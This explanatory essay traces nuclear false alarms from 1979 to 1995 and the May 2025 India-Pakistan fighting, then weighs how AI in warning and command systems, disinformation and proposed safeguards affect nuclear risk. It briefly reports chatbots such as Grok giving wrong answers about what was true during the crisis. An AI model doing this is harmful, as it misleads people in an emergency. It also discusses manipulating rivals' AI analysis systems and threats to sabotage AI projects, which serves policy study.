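On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. A technician had loaded a training tape simulating a large attack into a live computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. American forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives two reasons for doubting the warning. Tension with the Soviet Union was low, so people were sceptical from the start, and the radar stations reported no missiles.

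A single component caused the next errors. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, trace the false alert to a failing circuit. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. Kimball (2019) writes that a call the same night woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone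 Call* (2012) dates that call to November 1979, but 2,200 is the kind of number this fault produced.

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They received some satellite and radar data directly, as well as NORAD's processed version, and the direct data showed no launches. The numbers also differed between command posts and did not fit any pattern expected of an attack. The response still kept growing for a while. A Pentagon duty officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the procedure for such conferences, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that all was clear. A Soviet observer would have seen the take-off without knowing the reason for it.

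The same component had failed for six seconds on 28 May. It failed again on 6 June, and a software change meant to catch the error didn't do so immediately, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter.

Smaller incidents were common. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 conferences about signals that might have been missiles threatening North America, or roughly one every four days. They escalated to the second of three levels four times. The training tape and the faulty circuit caused two of these escalations. In another, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, and in the fourth, one of four missiles in a Soviet training launch seemed to threaten an unusual area. Officers never called the third-level conference, which would have included the president.

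Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because officers had recognised the machines' errors. They also asked whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack amid stray data. An intruder who could fill a warning system with obviously false data might teach its operators to ignore its warnings.

### Petrov, Able Archer 83 and the Norwegian rocket

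Tension was much higher on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. A new Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust, and reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars then detected no missiles. He later described his decision as little better than a fifty-fifty guess. Other officers would have had to act on his report before any Soviet launch, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack.

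Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. His advice may have stopped the two sides from reacting to each other.

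Historians disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. A secret 1990 review for the American president concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles argues from Eastern bloc archives that Soviet leaders knew it was an exercise and didn't expect an attack. The aircraft alert fits either account, since a cautious commander might order one even if he thought an attack unlikely.

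The 1990 review also described RYAN, a Soviet intelligence programme that looked for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Officers abroad had to report such things as lights burning late in government ministries, and some did so without believing that an attack was coming. Moscow's own instructions therefore produced a stream of worrying reports. A computer model compared Soviet and American strength using about 40,000 military, political and economic factors, on the assumption that a wide enough gap would tempt the United States to strike. If that assumption was wrong, the model could produce a false alarm even when its calculations were correct.

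In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of an American submarine missile, which could have been fired to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice didn't reach the radar crew. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated for what he said was the first time. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything. Good relations with Washington gave Yeltsin little reason to expect an attack.

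A list of narrow escapes can't show how often human judgement fails, because it includes only the cases where disaster was avoided. Zatsepina (2026) adds in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that other incidents may still be secret, so software trained on the public record would learn from incomplete data.

### What an alarm is worth

An alarm deserves more trust in a crisis than in calm times, as the earlier example of the warning officer showed. The same reasoning shows what further evidence is worth. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the periods when there is no attack. If p is the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds, the chance that the alarm is right is

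0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)).

The table sets p, the probability of an attack in a given period, at 1 in 100,000 in calm times and 1 in 100 in a crisis. Over 10,000 crisis periods, the system would detect 99 of the 100 expected attacks and give about ten false alarms, so an alarm would be right about 91 percent of the time.

| Evidence | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
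|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| One alarm, from a system with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% | 99% |
| One alarm, from a system with ten times as many false alarms | 0.1% | 50% |
| An alarm that a second, independent system confirms | 91% | 99.99% |
| An alarm when a second, independent system sees nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

The last row describes what happened in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Even in a crisis, if a second sensor detects nothing, the chance that an attack is under way falls from 91 to 9 percent, provided that the sensor would have detected a real attack by then. Waiting for the second sensor is therefore very valuable, but it may be the first step a frightened government feels it has no time for.

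A crisis can also make false alarms more common, because both sides move more aircraft, test more equipment and put tired people on duty. Trinkunas and Lin describe a case from the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, when a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin it wrongly triggered the alarm for the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off. Using the figures above, a leader who ignored a tenfold rise in false alarms would estimate a 91 percent chance of an attack when the real chance was 50 percent.

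The probability p is a belief about the enemy's intentions, so nobody can look it up. If a false news report raised a leader's estimate of p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the leader's confidence in the same alarm would rise from about 50 to 91 percent. A fabricated video can therefore change how people respond to radar data without affecting the radar.

### Why Petrov's reasoning might fail next time

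Petrov's most famous reason for judging the 1983 alarm false was that five missiles were too few for an attack. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show small numbers. Seeing five would then reduce the crisis figure from 91 to about 9 percent. But if the enemy was thought to be planning a small strike on the leadership, so that half of all plausible attacks would begin with so few missiles, the figure would fall only to about 83 percent. In 1995 even a single Norwegian rocket was worrying, because it might have been a shot meant to blind the radars.

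Better sensors would help in both calm and crisis, as the second row of the table shows. Software trained on thousands of examples of sunlight on clouds would probably have rejected the false launches Petrov saw, and Zatsepina cites researchers who expect AI to make detection more reliable in this way. Such software would be less useful against an error that nobody had recorded. The 1979 tape would be hard for any pattern-recognition software to reject by appearance alone, because its makers designed it to look like an attack.

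AI could also remove the check that worked in 1980, when the command posts found the error by comparing NORAD's processed picture with direct data from the sensors. A system that combined satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports into one probability would be easier to read, but it would hide such disagreements unless its designers chose to show them. Two screens that depend on the same model also don't count as independent systems in the table.

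A combined estimate can also count the same fear twice. If the software has already raised its figure because relations are bad, an officer who raises it again for the same reason will be too confident. The officer can avoid this only by knowing what value of p the software used.

### Four days in May 2025

The most recent fighting between two nuclear powers is an example of misperception in a conflict fought with modern technology. *Four Days in May* (2025), a Stimson Center study by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the fighting from public evidence that he calls tentative.

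On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India had published little to link Pakistan with the group responsible, but Pakistan's long record of supporting militants led most outside governments to accept the charge. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure, avoiding military targets to show restraint. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft, but the evidence supports at most four.

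That night Pakistan appears to have sent drones against targets across northern and western India. India named 15 targets and attacked air defences in Pakistan the next morning. It described this as a response in the same domain and with the same intensity. Pakistan's military denied sending any drones, so the Pakistani public saw India's response as an unprovoked second attack. Some members of the elite complained in private that their government should have hit back the night before. Even Pakistanis who believed India's account might have thought strikes on Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities, were out of proportion.

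The drone attacks continued the following night. On 9 May American officials received alarming intelligence, and Vice President JD Vance telephoned Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of intelligence suggesting that India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan, which made officials fear nuclear escalation. The heaviest fighting began that night, after the call.

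In the early hours of 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles, all of which landed in India. No evidence supports the claim. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing ballistic missiles, or may have detected real preparations for an Indian attack and misread them. India struck at least 11 sites that night, and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases. By morning neither side could be sure which of them was due to strike next. They agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon over a military hotline, after American diplomacy.

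### Where the nuclear danger lay

One of India's targets was Nur Khan, an airbase near Islamabad. Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, which handles nuclear planning, has offices in the same military area, more than a kilometre from the base. McClafferty drew on interviews with 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries, and considers this strike the greatest risk of inadvertent escalation in the conflict. Former Indian officers told her it was not an attack on nuclear facilities, though one said hitting a target so close to a nuclear site was in a sense a message. Pakistan could have read the strike as preparation to cut off its nuclear command.

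A few hours later Reuters reported, citing Pakistan's military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said no meeting was scheduled. Indian officials had to guess whether the report reflected a nuclear signal, a precaution or confusion.

McClafferty concludes that India and Pakistan escalated mostly on purpose in May 2025 and thought they could control the result. Clary likewise finds that both calibrated their attacks, although each was sometimes surprised by the other's choices. These findings weaken any claim that confusion drove the fighting, but an accident during it could still have been mistaken for an attack. When India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan protested without retaliating. On 10 May 2025, India was firing BrahMos missiles deliberately,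 and Pakistan would have had no reason to treat another one as a mistake.

### Who believed the false reports

False reports spread very quickly. According to Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025), news outlets announced that Pakistan's main port at Karachi had been destroyed, that Islamabad had fallen and that the head of Pakistan's army might have been arrested. Neog's *A Live-Streamed Crisis* describes fabricated videos of Modi and his foreign minister apologising to Pakistan, and a fabricated recording of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat. Television channels also presented video-game footage and pictures from other wars as live coverage. South Asian Voices reports that chatbots such as Grok sometimes gave wrong answers when people asked them what was true.

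The most dangerous rumour was that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. It rested on unclear videos, at least one of them from another conflict, and false stories about radiation leaks. India's air force denied the strike. A government is much harder to fool about its own forces than about its enemy's, and Pakistan's leaders could ask the people guarding the site. If they had been unable to check, they might have thought that India had begun to disarm them.

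There is strong evidence that these reports affected the public. Neog, who directs a research institute in India, found it hard to tell what was real. A friend in the city of Jammu sent her a panicked message during a blackout, while local WhatsApp groups spread false warnings of shortages. Official corrections had limited reach. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* quotes a journalists' network complaining that several media outlets ignored even the Indian government's own clarifications. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, partly blame social media companies because their software promotes whatever holds attention, and attention peaks when reliable information is scarcest.

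There is much less evidence about leaders. Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* confirmed that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his air force in the Senate by citing a Daily Telegraph article that did not exist. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* says the page might have been made with AI. The fabrication reached a senior minister, but Alt News dates his speech to 15 May, five days after the ceasefire, and the speech concerned a victory already claimed.

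An Indian journalist close to the government reported that Pakistani officers used the hotline on 10 May to raise fears of an imminent attack on Karachi port. Indian television had already falsely reported that the port had been destroyed, so the call may be another sign of misinformation affecting the crisis. But Indian warships were at sea, which gave Pakistan a real reason to worry, and Clary doubts some details of the journalist's account.

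No public evidence shows that a fabricated picture or recording changed a military decision in those four days. McClafferty argues that disinformation could speed up escalation, and several of the people she interviewed had trouble telling reliable reports from false ones. But most of them were watching from outside government, and cabinet records remain closed. Official falsehoods probably did more harm. Pakistan's denial of its drone attacks did not require AI, and it changed how a whole country understood the next day's fighting.

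False beliefs may even have helped to end the conflict. Pakistan apparently agreed to seek a ceasefire before it could have known how little damage its missiles had done, and believing that it had hit back hard made it easier to stop. Each side could then declare victory, but the lessons they drew could be dangerous later. India believes it showed that it can use conventional force without nuclear escalation, and Pakistan believes it showed that India cannot. If both rely on those lessons in the next crisis, at least one will be wrong about how the other will respond.

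### Two meanings of deterrence

India and Pakistan disagreed about what had happened, but Zatsepina examines a deeper problem, in which two states disagree about what deterrence is. In Western usage, deterrence mostly means threatening a response so that an opponent will not act. The Russian word *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining". It covers active steps to limit what an opponent does in peace and war, including conventional strikes, information operations and nuclear signals. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

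She argues that each side will build AI software around its own idea of deterrence, so the software will interpret the other side's moves by the wrong standard. Leaders short of time, she argues, will then treat its output as objective, particularly if it matches what they already feared.

Suppose Russia moves short-range nuclear missiles early in a crisis, intending to restrain NATO. A Western system designed on the assumption that nuclear forces move only shortly before use might report preparations for an attack. If NATO deliberately kept its forces still to avoid provocation, a Russian system designed on the assumption that states act to restrain their opponents might report that NATO lacked the will to fight. Both systems would be working as designed, so checking them for faults would not reveal the error.

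Zatsepina describes this as a conceptual argument and makes no claim about what Russia has built. The nearest evidence she gives is a 2021 statement by experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre. They recommended using AI to analyse the political and military situation in support of decisions on strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final say. Their recommendation doesn't show that such a system exists.

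The two traditions also differ less than they first appear to. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" is a Western theory of useful uncertainty, and NATO's nuclear members also keep their thresholds vague. People also make the mistake without software. Zatsepina cites American analysts who assumed that Russia hoped to exploit a shortage of small American warheads, but specialists on Russian strategy could not find such a plan in Russian military doctrine. The United States began putting a smaller warhead on its submarines in 2019, partly to correct the belief it attributed to Russia.

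Software might make this kind of error easier to find. Engineers can give a model the same troop movements under different countries' names and see whether its answer changes, a test that is hard to run on a general. They can also ask it to interpret a move by both definitions. But they can't teach it a threshold that Russia keeps secret or has not decided. An accurate model would then give a wide range of possibilities, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may prefer a system that gives a single number.

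Russian military thinkers have long been interested in reflexive control, which means shaping what an opponent sees so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. An AI system that a government used to interpret signals would be an obvious target. If Russia had access to a similar model, it could test signals on it instead of guessing how a group of advisers might react.

### Fear of a breakthrough that nobody has made

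A technology can affect a rivalry before it works. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence correct this belief and estimate the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The programmes that the mistaken belief had helped to start already had budgets and supporters.

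AI invites similar fears because outsiders can count missile silos in satellite photographs but can't see how well a program interprets sonar recordings. Zatsepina reports that Russian leaders present Western military AI as a threat and fear falling behind, and she connects this with the Soviet habit of trying to "catch up and overtake" the United States. Trinkunas and Lin describe states testing and fielding weapons in response to hype. They note that the new weapons used in Ukraine, including hypersonic missiles, have not performed as forecast before the war.

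Building new submarines in response to a doubtful claim about a sensor can be reasonable. A new class takes well over a decade to design and build, so a government that sees a 10 percent chance that its present fleet will become visible by then may not want to wait for proof. Its rival will see only the new submarines, and may conclude that they are for a first strike. An exaggerated claim could therefore start Jervis's spiral even if physics prevents the sensor from ever working.

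The danger of an exaggerated claim about a sensor in a crisis depends on who believes it. In Ellsberg's comparison, a working sensor would cut the loss from striking first from 60 to 20, while the loss from being struck would be 100. A leader who trusts the sensor and sees a one-in-four chance of enemy attack will expect to lose 20 by striking and 25 by waiting, and so will strike. If the sensor doesn't work, the expected loss from striking is 60, more than double the loss from waiting.

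Now suppose the leader knows the sensor is useless but the rival thinks it works. The rival, fearing for its submarines, sends them all to sea and puts its missiles on alert. The leader sees these preparations and raises the estimated chance of an attack from 25 to 65 percent. That is above the 60 percent threshold for a state with no sensor, so the rival's mistaken belief about the sensor has given the leader a reason to strike first.

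Doubt about the sensor can protect against the first mistake. A leader who gives it an even chance of working expects to lose 40 by striking first, and so will wait unless an attack seems more than 40 percent likely. Reluctance to risk a country on untested software may be one of the better safeguards against a disarming strike. But the potential victim will be alarmed by an even chance that its submarines are visible, and may disperse them or loosen control over their weapons as a precaution.

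A state can also create doubt on purpose. Early in the war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on what he called a special regime of combat duty, and in autumn 2022 American officials seriously feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. According to Trinkunas and Lin, the United States kept sending arms but more slowly, testing step by step what Russia would tolerate. This caution did not calm the war overall, because Ukraine responded to the slower supply by building its own long-range drones and cruise missiles, which American officials could not stop it from using.

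## What proposed safeguards could achieve

Washington chose to be cautious over Ukraine and could have reversed that choice at any time. Treaties are meant to make restraint more dependable, but few remained by the end of 2026. New START, which capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy, expired in February without a successor. In May the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without consensus, even though its chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

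Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the arms control the two superpowers built during the Cold War can work for three nuclear peers. Most proposals for AI are more modest. Governments would make promises, conduct safety reviews, give advance notice and set up hotlines, but would not have to give up any warheads.

### Promises of human control

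Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements and lists none by Israel or North Korea.

| State | Date | What stays under human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |
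| Britain | June 2022 | Its nuclear weapons, politically and at all times, however it uses AI |
| France | August 2022 | Every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement has a "decisive role", with oversight by top leaders |
| China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
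| Pakistan | 2024 | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use |

The American and French wording on human control covers both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the information leaders receive, while China's joint statement with the United States covers only the decision. Pakistan has endorsed "meaningful human control" over nuclear use, but Russia opposes putting that phrase into international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put human control into practice.

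The Pentagon defines a human as "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorise its targets, and "on the loop" if the person can only step in to stop it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states have not settled which arrangement they mean or which actions must stay under human control. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly means command software, while the American term also includes warning and planning. A joint ban on AI in nuclear command might therefore cover American early-warning radars but not Chinese ones.

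The Soviet Perimeter system would arguably satisfy most of these promises, because it still required an officer in the bunker to launch. None of the promises would have prevented the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, since people were already in control during all of them.

The largest gap is in warning and analysis. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help interpret large streams of data. That is compatible with the American promise as long as a person reads the results. But a person who reads only a summary may not be able to tell what the software left out. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to write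 technical criteria for how and when people stay involved in each nuclear-related process, which would at least make the promise specific enough for violations to be identified.

### Why a promise is hard to check

Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't confirm that a launch system contains no AI unless they examine its software, and no government would let a rival do that. Even if one did, its engineers could install a different version after the inspectors left. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges that agreements to restrict AI are difficult to verify, and suggests that states also manage the risk by imposing limits on themselves.

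A rival learns very little from an unverified promise. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its opponent is secretly automating launch. If every honest state and 90 percent of cheating states would promise not to do this, hearing the promise lowers the estimate only to about 18 percent. If the consequences of being caught were serious enough that only 30 percent of cheating states would make the promise, the estimate would fall to about 7 percent.

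The promise of human control is more useful against automated threats. In the Estonia experiment, automation made Russia's threat more credible to the public, but Russia could gain that advantage only by announcing that the automated system was on. A state that had promised human control would therefore have to break its promise publicly, and no inspector would be needed to detect the violation. A secret system built to guarantee retaliation, as Perimeter was, could still go undetected.

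Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, because automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If they are right, the states most tempted to automate are the least likely to keep the promise, and more secure retaliatory forces would reduce that temptation more than better wording would.

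Limits on hardware might be easier to check than limits on software. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Scharre and Depp proposed agreements on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles and on AI in nuclear systems. Satellites may see the shipyard work and sea trials that a large uncrewed submarine needs, but they could not see what it carried.

### Reviewing one's own systems

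A state can reduce some risks without having to trust other states. One way is a fail-safe review, an independent, periodic examination of how a country's nuclear and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, promotes these reviews. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams argues that all nuclear-armed states need new reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but she thinks neither assumption may still hold. She adds that few AI developers understand nuclear operations and few nuclear officers understand advanced AI.

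The false alert of June 1980 suggests that such reviews could find real faults. An outsider might well have asked beforehand what would happen if a zero in NORAD's test messages changed. A reviewer today could ask whether two warning screens depend on the same model, or whether officers can still see the raw sensor data when the software's estimate looks wrong.

Testing can't provide all the assurance that those who run a nuclear force would want. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its owner can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. These figures assume that the tests resemble real crises, and a developer who replaces the model has to start testing again.

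A government could announce that it had carried out a review and share the method, while keeping the findings secret. Publishing the findings would show its enemies where to attack, but complete secrecy would do little to reassure them. Even an undisclosed review would make the reviewed state safer, along with its rivals, who would be among the victims of an accidental launch.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. One such firebreak could be a physical gap between the analysis software and the launch equipment. The person operating that equipment could still be misled by bad analysis.

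Kimball also wants states to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation so that people have more time to find mistakes. Su and colleagues, however, find that states which plan to launch on warning appear to be holding to the practice more firmly. They quote a retired Chinese missile officer who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed.

### What Beijing might accept

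Perry World House launched a project in November 2026 to find near-term and longer-term measures that address AI and nuclear weapons together. Its main idea is that governments have lost interest in nuclear arms control but are worried about AI, so nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on talks about AI. The organisers plan to judge each proposal partly by whether Beijing could support it and partly by what different leaders in Washington and the other nuclear powers might accept.

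There is good reason to think China might prefer this route. It has refused to negotiate limits on warheads with the United States and Russia, which have far more of them, and secrecy helps protect its smaller arsenal. In AI, by contrast, Perry World House regards China as a global leader alongside the United States. China's record fits this explanation, since it accepted the statement on human control in 2024 and a channel for AI incidents in 2026, neither of which required it to reveal anything about its forces. Proposals for conduct and communication therefore look more promising than proposals for inspection, at least at first, although they would not solve the verification problem.

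Perry World House argues that an agreement on AI could stay relevant for years, despite the common objection that the technology changes too quickly, because the pace at which armed forces can absorb AI matters more and is slow. It adds that AI's commercial origins help, because companies' standards and testing practices are partly public and an agreement can refer to them. The argument about pace is reasonable for warning systems, which take years to replace, but less convincing for intelligence analysis, where an office can adopt a new model in an afternoon. An agreement would probably last longer if it described a function, such as keeping raw sensor data visible beside any AI estimate, rather than a kind of model.

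### Leaving missile submarines alone

Schelling thought both sides were safer if neither could find the other's submarines. That suggests the two navies could agree not to follow each other's ballistic missile submarines. Following them from port remains the most practical way to keep track of quiet ones, so the agreement would directly protect second-strike capability.

An agreement between two navies not to follow each other's submarines out of port could delay an attacker, even though either navy could break it. Suppose ten submarines are on 75-day patrols with evenly spaced departures, and an attacker can detect a quiet submarine only as it leaves port. If the attacker starts cheating when a crisis begins, it will be following at most four of the ten after 30 days and will need 75 days to follow them all. Many crises would be over by then. Without the agreement, the attacker might already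 be following several submarines when the crisis began.

A ban on trailing ballistic missile submarines would be hard to verify, because a submarine that follows another successfully leaves no evidence, and the other side would detect only failed attempts. No navy would give up the vessels and sensors involved, because it needs them against attack submarines. American governments have also long wanted the ability to limit damage in a nuclear war, so the United States would be giving up something it values, while China would probably be giving up much less.

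A narrower version might work in the bastions near the Chinese and Russian coasts, where China and Russia could detect some cheating with their own sensors. But in a conventional war, Chinese attack submarines could shelter in a protected zone between raids on American ships, and an American commander would be under great pressure to pursue them there. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. A long-endurance drone built to follow missile submarines would be a good candidate, since neither side depends on one yet.

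### Notice of tests and exercises

Advance notice helps a warning crew recognise a harmless missile launch. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, and India and Pakistan made a similar agreement in 2005. The South Asian agreement does not cover cruise missiles, such as the BrahMos that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. Extending it to cruise missiles could not provide notice of an accident, but it would let Pakistan rule out a planned test if it detected a launch without prior notice.

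The American record from 1979 and 1980 gives a rough idea of what advance notice of launches can achieve. Four signals led officers to call a second-level conference, and notice could have explained only one of them, the Soviet training launch. Notice also has to reach the radar crew, which it did not do before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995. Requiring the crew to acknowledge each notice would fix that at little cost. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build a joint centre in Moscow for sharing launch data, but they never opened it.

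Notice of exercises is less reassuring, because a state can use an exercise as cover. Russian troops were taking part in announced exercises in Belarus shortly before they invaded Ukraine in 2022. Notice also covers only the event itself. China's missile test over the Pacific in July 2026 added to uncertainty about why China was enlarging its nuclear forces, and knowing the date and target area would not have resolved that uncertainty.

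### Contact after a suspected attack

Shared forensic standards would make attributions easier to compare between countries. A standard could specify which records a victim keeps, how investigators express their confidence, and what separate evidence they need to show whose AI agent acted, who deployed it and who gave the order. It could also set out a procedure for asking an AI company to trace an agent. The clearest benefit would be fewer false alarms, which always strengthens deterrence in the model by Baliga and colleagues. A standard would do less against impersonation, because an attacker can read it and plant the evidence it requires. Governments would also still withhold secret sources, so an accused state could say that the case was incomplete.

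A crisis hotline addresses a different problem: the accused state may know something the victim doesn't. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents after a summit in September 2026. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and scheduled talks on AI for November. China's one-page statement gave few details, and the two governments used different terms for the subject. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI.

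If the accused state only denies responsibility during a call, the victim learns almost nothing, because a guilty state would deny it too. Records can be more informative. Suppose the victim thinks the accused is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that an innocent state could produce convincing records 60 percent of the time, while a guilty one could fake them 10 percent of the time. If the records arrive, the chance of guilt falls from 50 to 14 percent. If they don't, it rises to 69 percent. An innocent government that can't find out what its own companies' AI agents did would therefore look guiltier after the call. For the channel to work well, each government needs a quick way to get records from its AI developers. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI held the records that explained the attack.

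The channel would matter most if a third party were trying to start a war. In the earlier example, a provocation during a severe crisis had about a 41 percent chance of success. Prompt contact could disrupt the last two of its four steps, which are hasty retaliation by the victim and escalation by the accused state. If contact cut the chance of each from 80 to 50 percent, the provocation's chance of success would fall to 16 percent.

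These safeguards depend on each side answering the other's calls in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. Officials would get to know their counterparts, and the two sides could agree in advance who calls whom, and how soon, after a suspected AI or cyber incident. They would also have to authenticate the line, since AI can imitate a minister's voice, and switch it to encryption that resists quantum computers.

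A hotline might prevent a missile launch or help limit what follows, but some decisions leave no time for a call. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds in May 2025 to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some writers think the most dangerous moment will come when one state is about to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI, propose deterring states from trying. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

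1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to escape nuclear retaliation.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival. They would also suffer if the developer lost control of the system.
3. Advanced AI needs huge data centres and fragile supply chains, which rivals can attack.
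4. Each state will therefore expect its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, and will be less inclined to make one.

The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, agree on ways to inspect one another's projects, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

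Under MAIM, rivals threaten to stop a state's AI project, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. The threat to stop the project is a weaker deterrent if the state has little else to lose. Suppose a government values dominance at 100, the project costs 20, and sabotage would succeed 70 percent of the time. The expected gain from trying is still 0.3 × 100 − 20, or 10. If the attempt also carries a 5 percent chance of a war that the government values at −1,000, the expected gain becomes a loss of 40. In this example, deterrence depends on the danger of war, much as in Schelling's rocking boat, because the threat of sabotage alone is not enough. MAIM would therefore increase the risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk from AI.

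### Whether anyone could see the line being crossed

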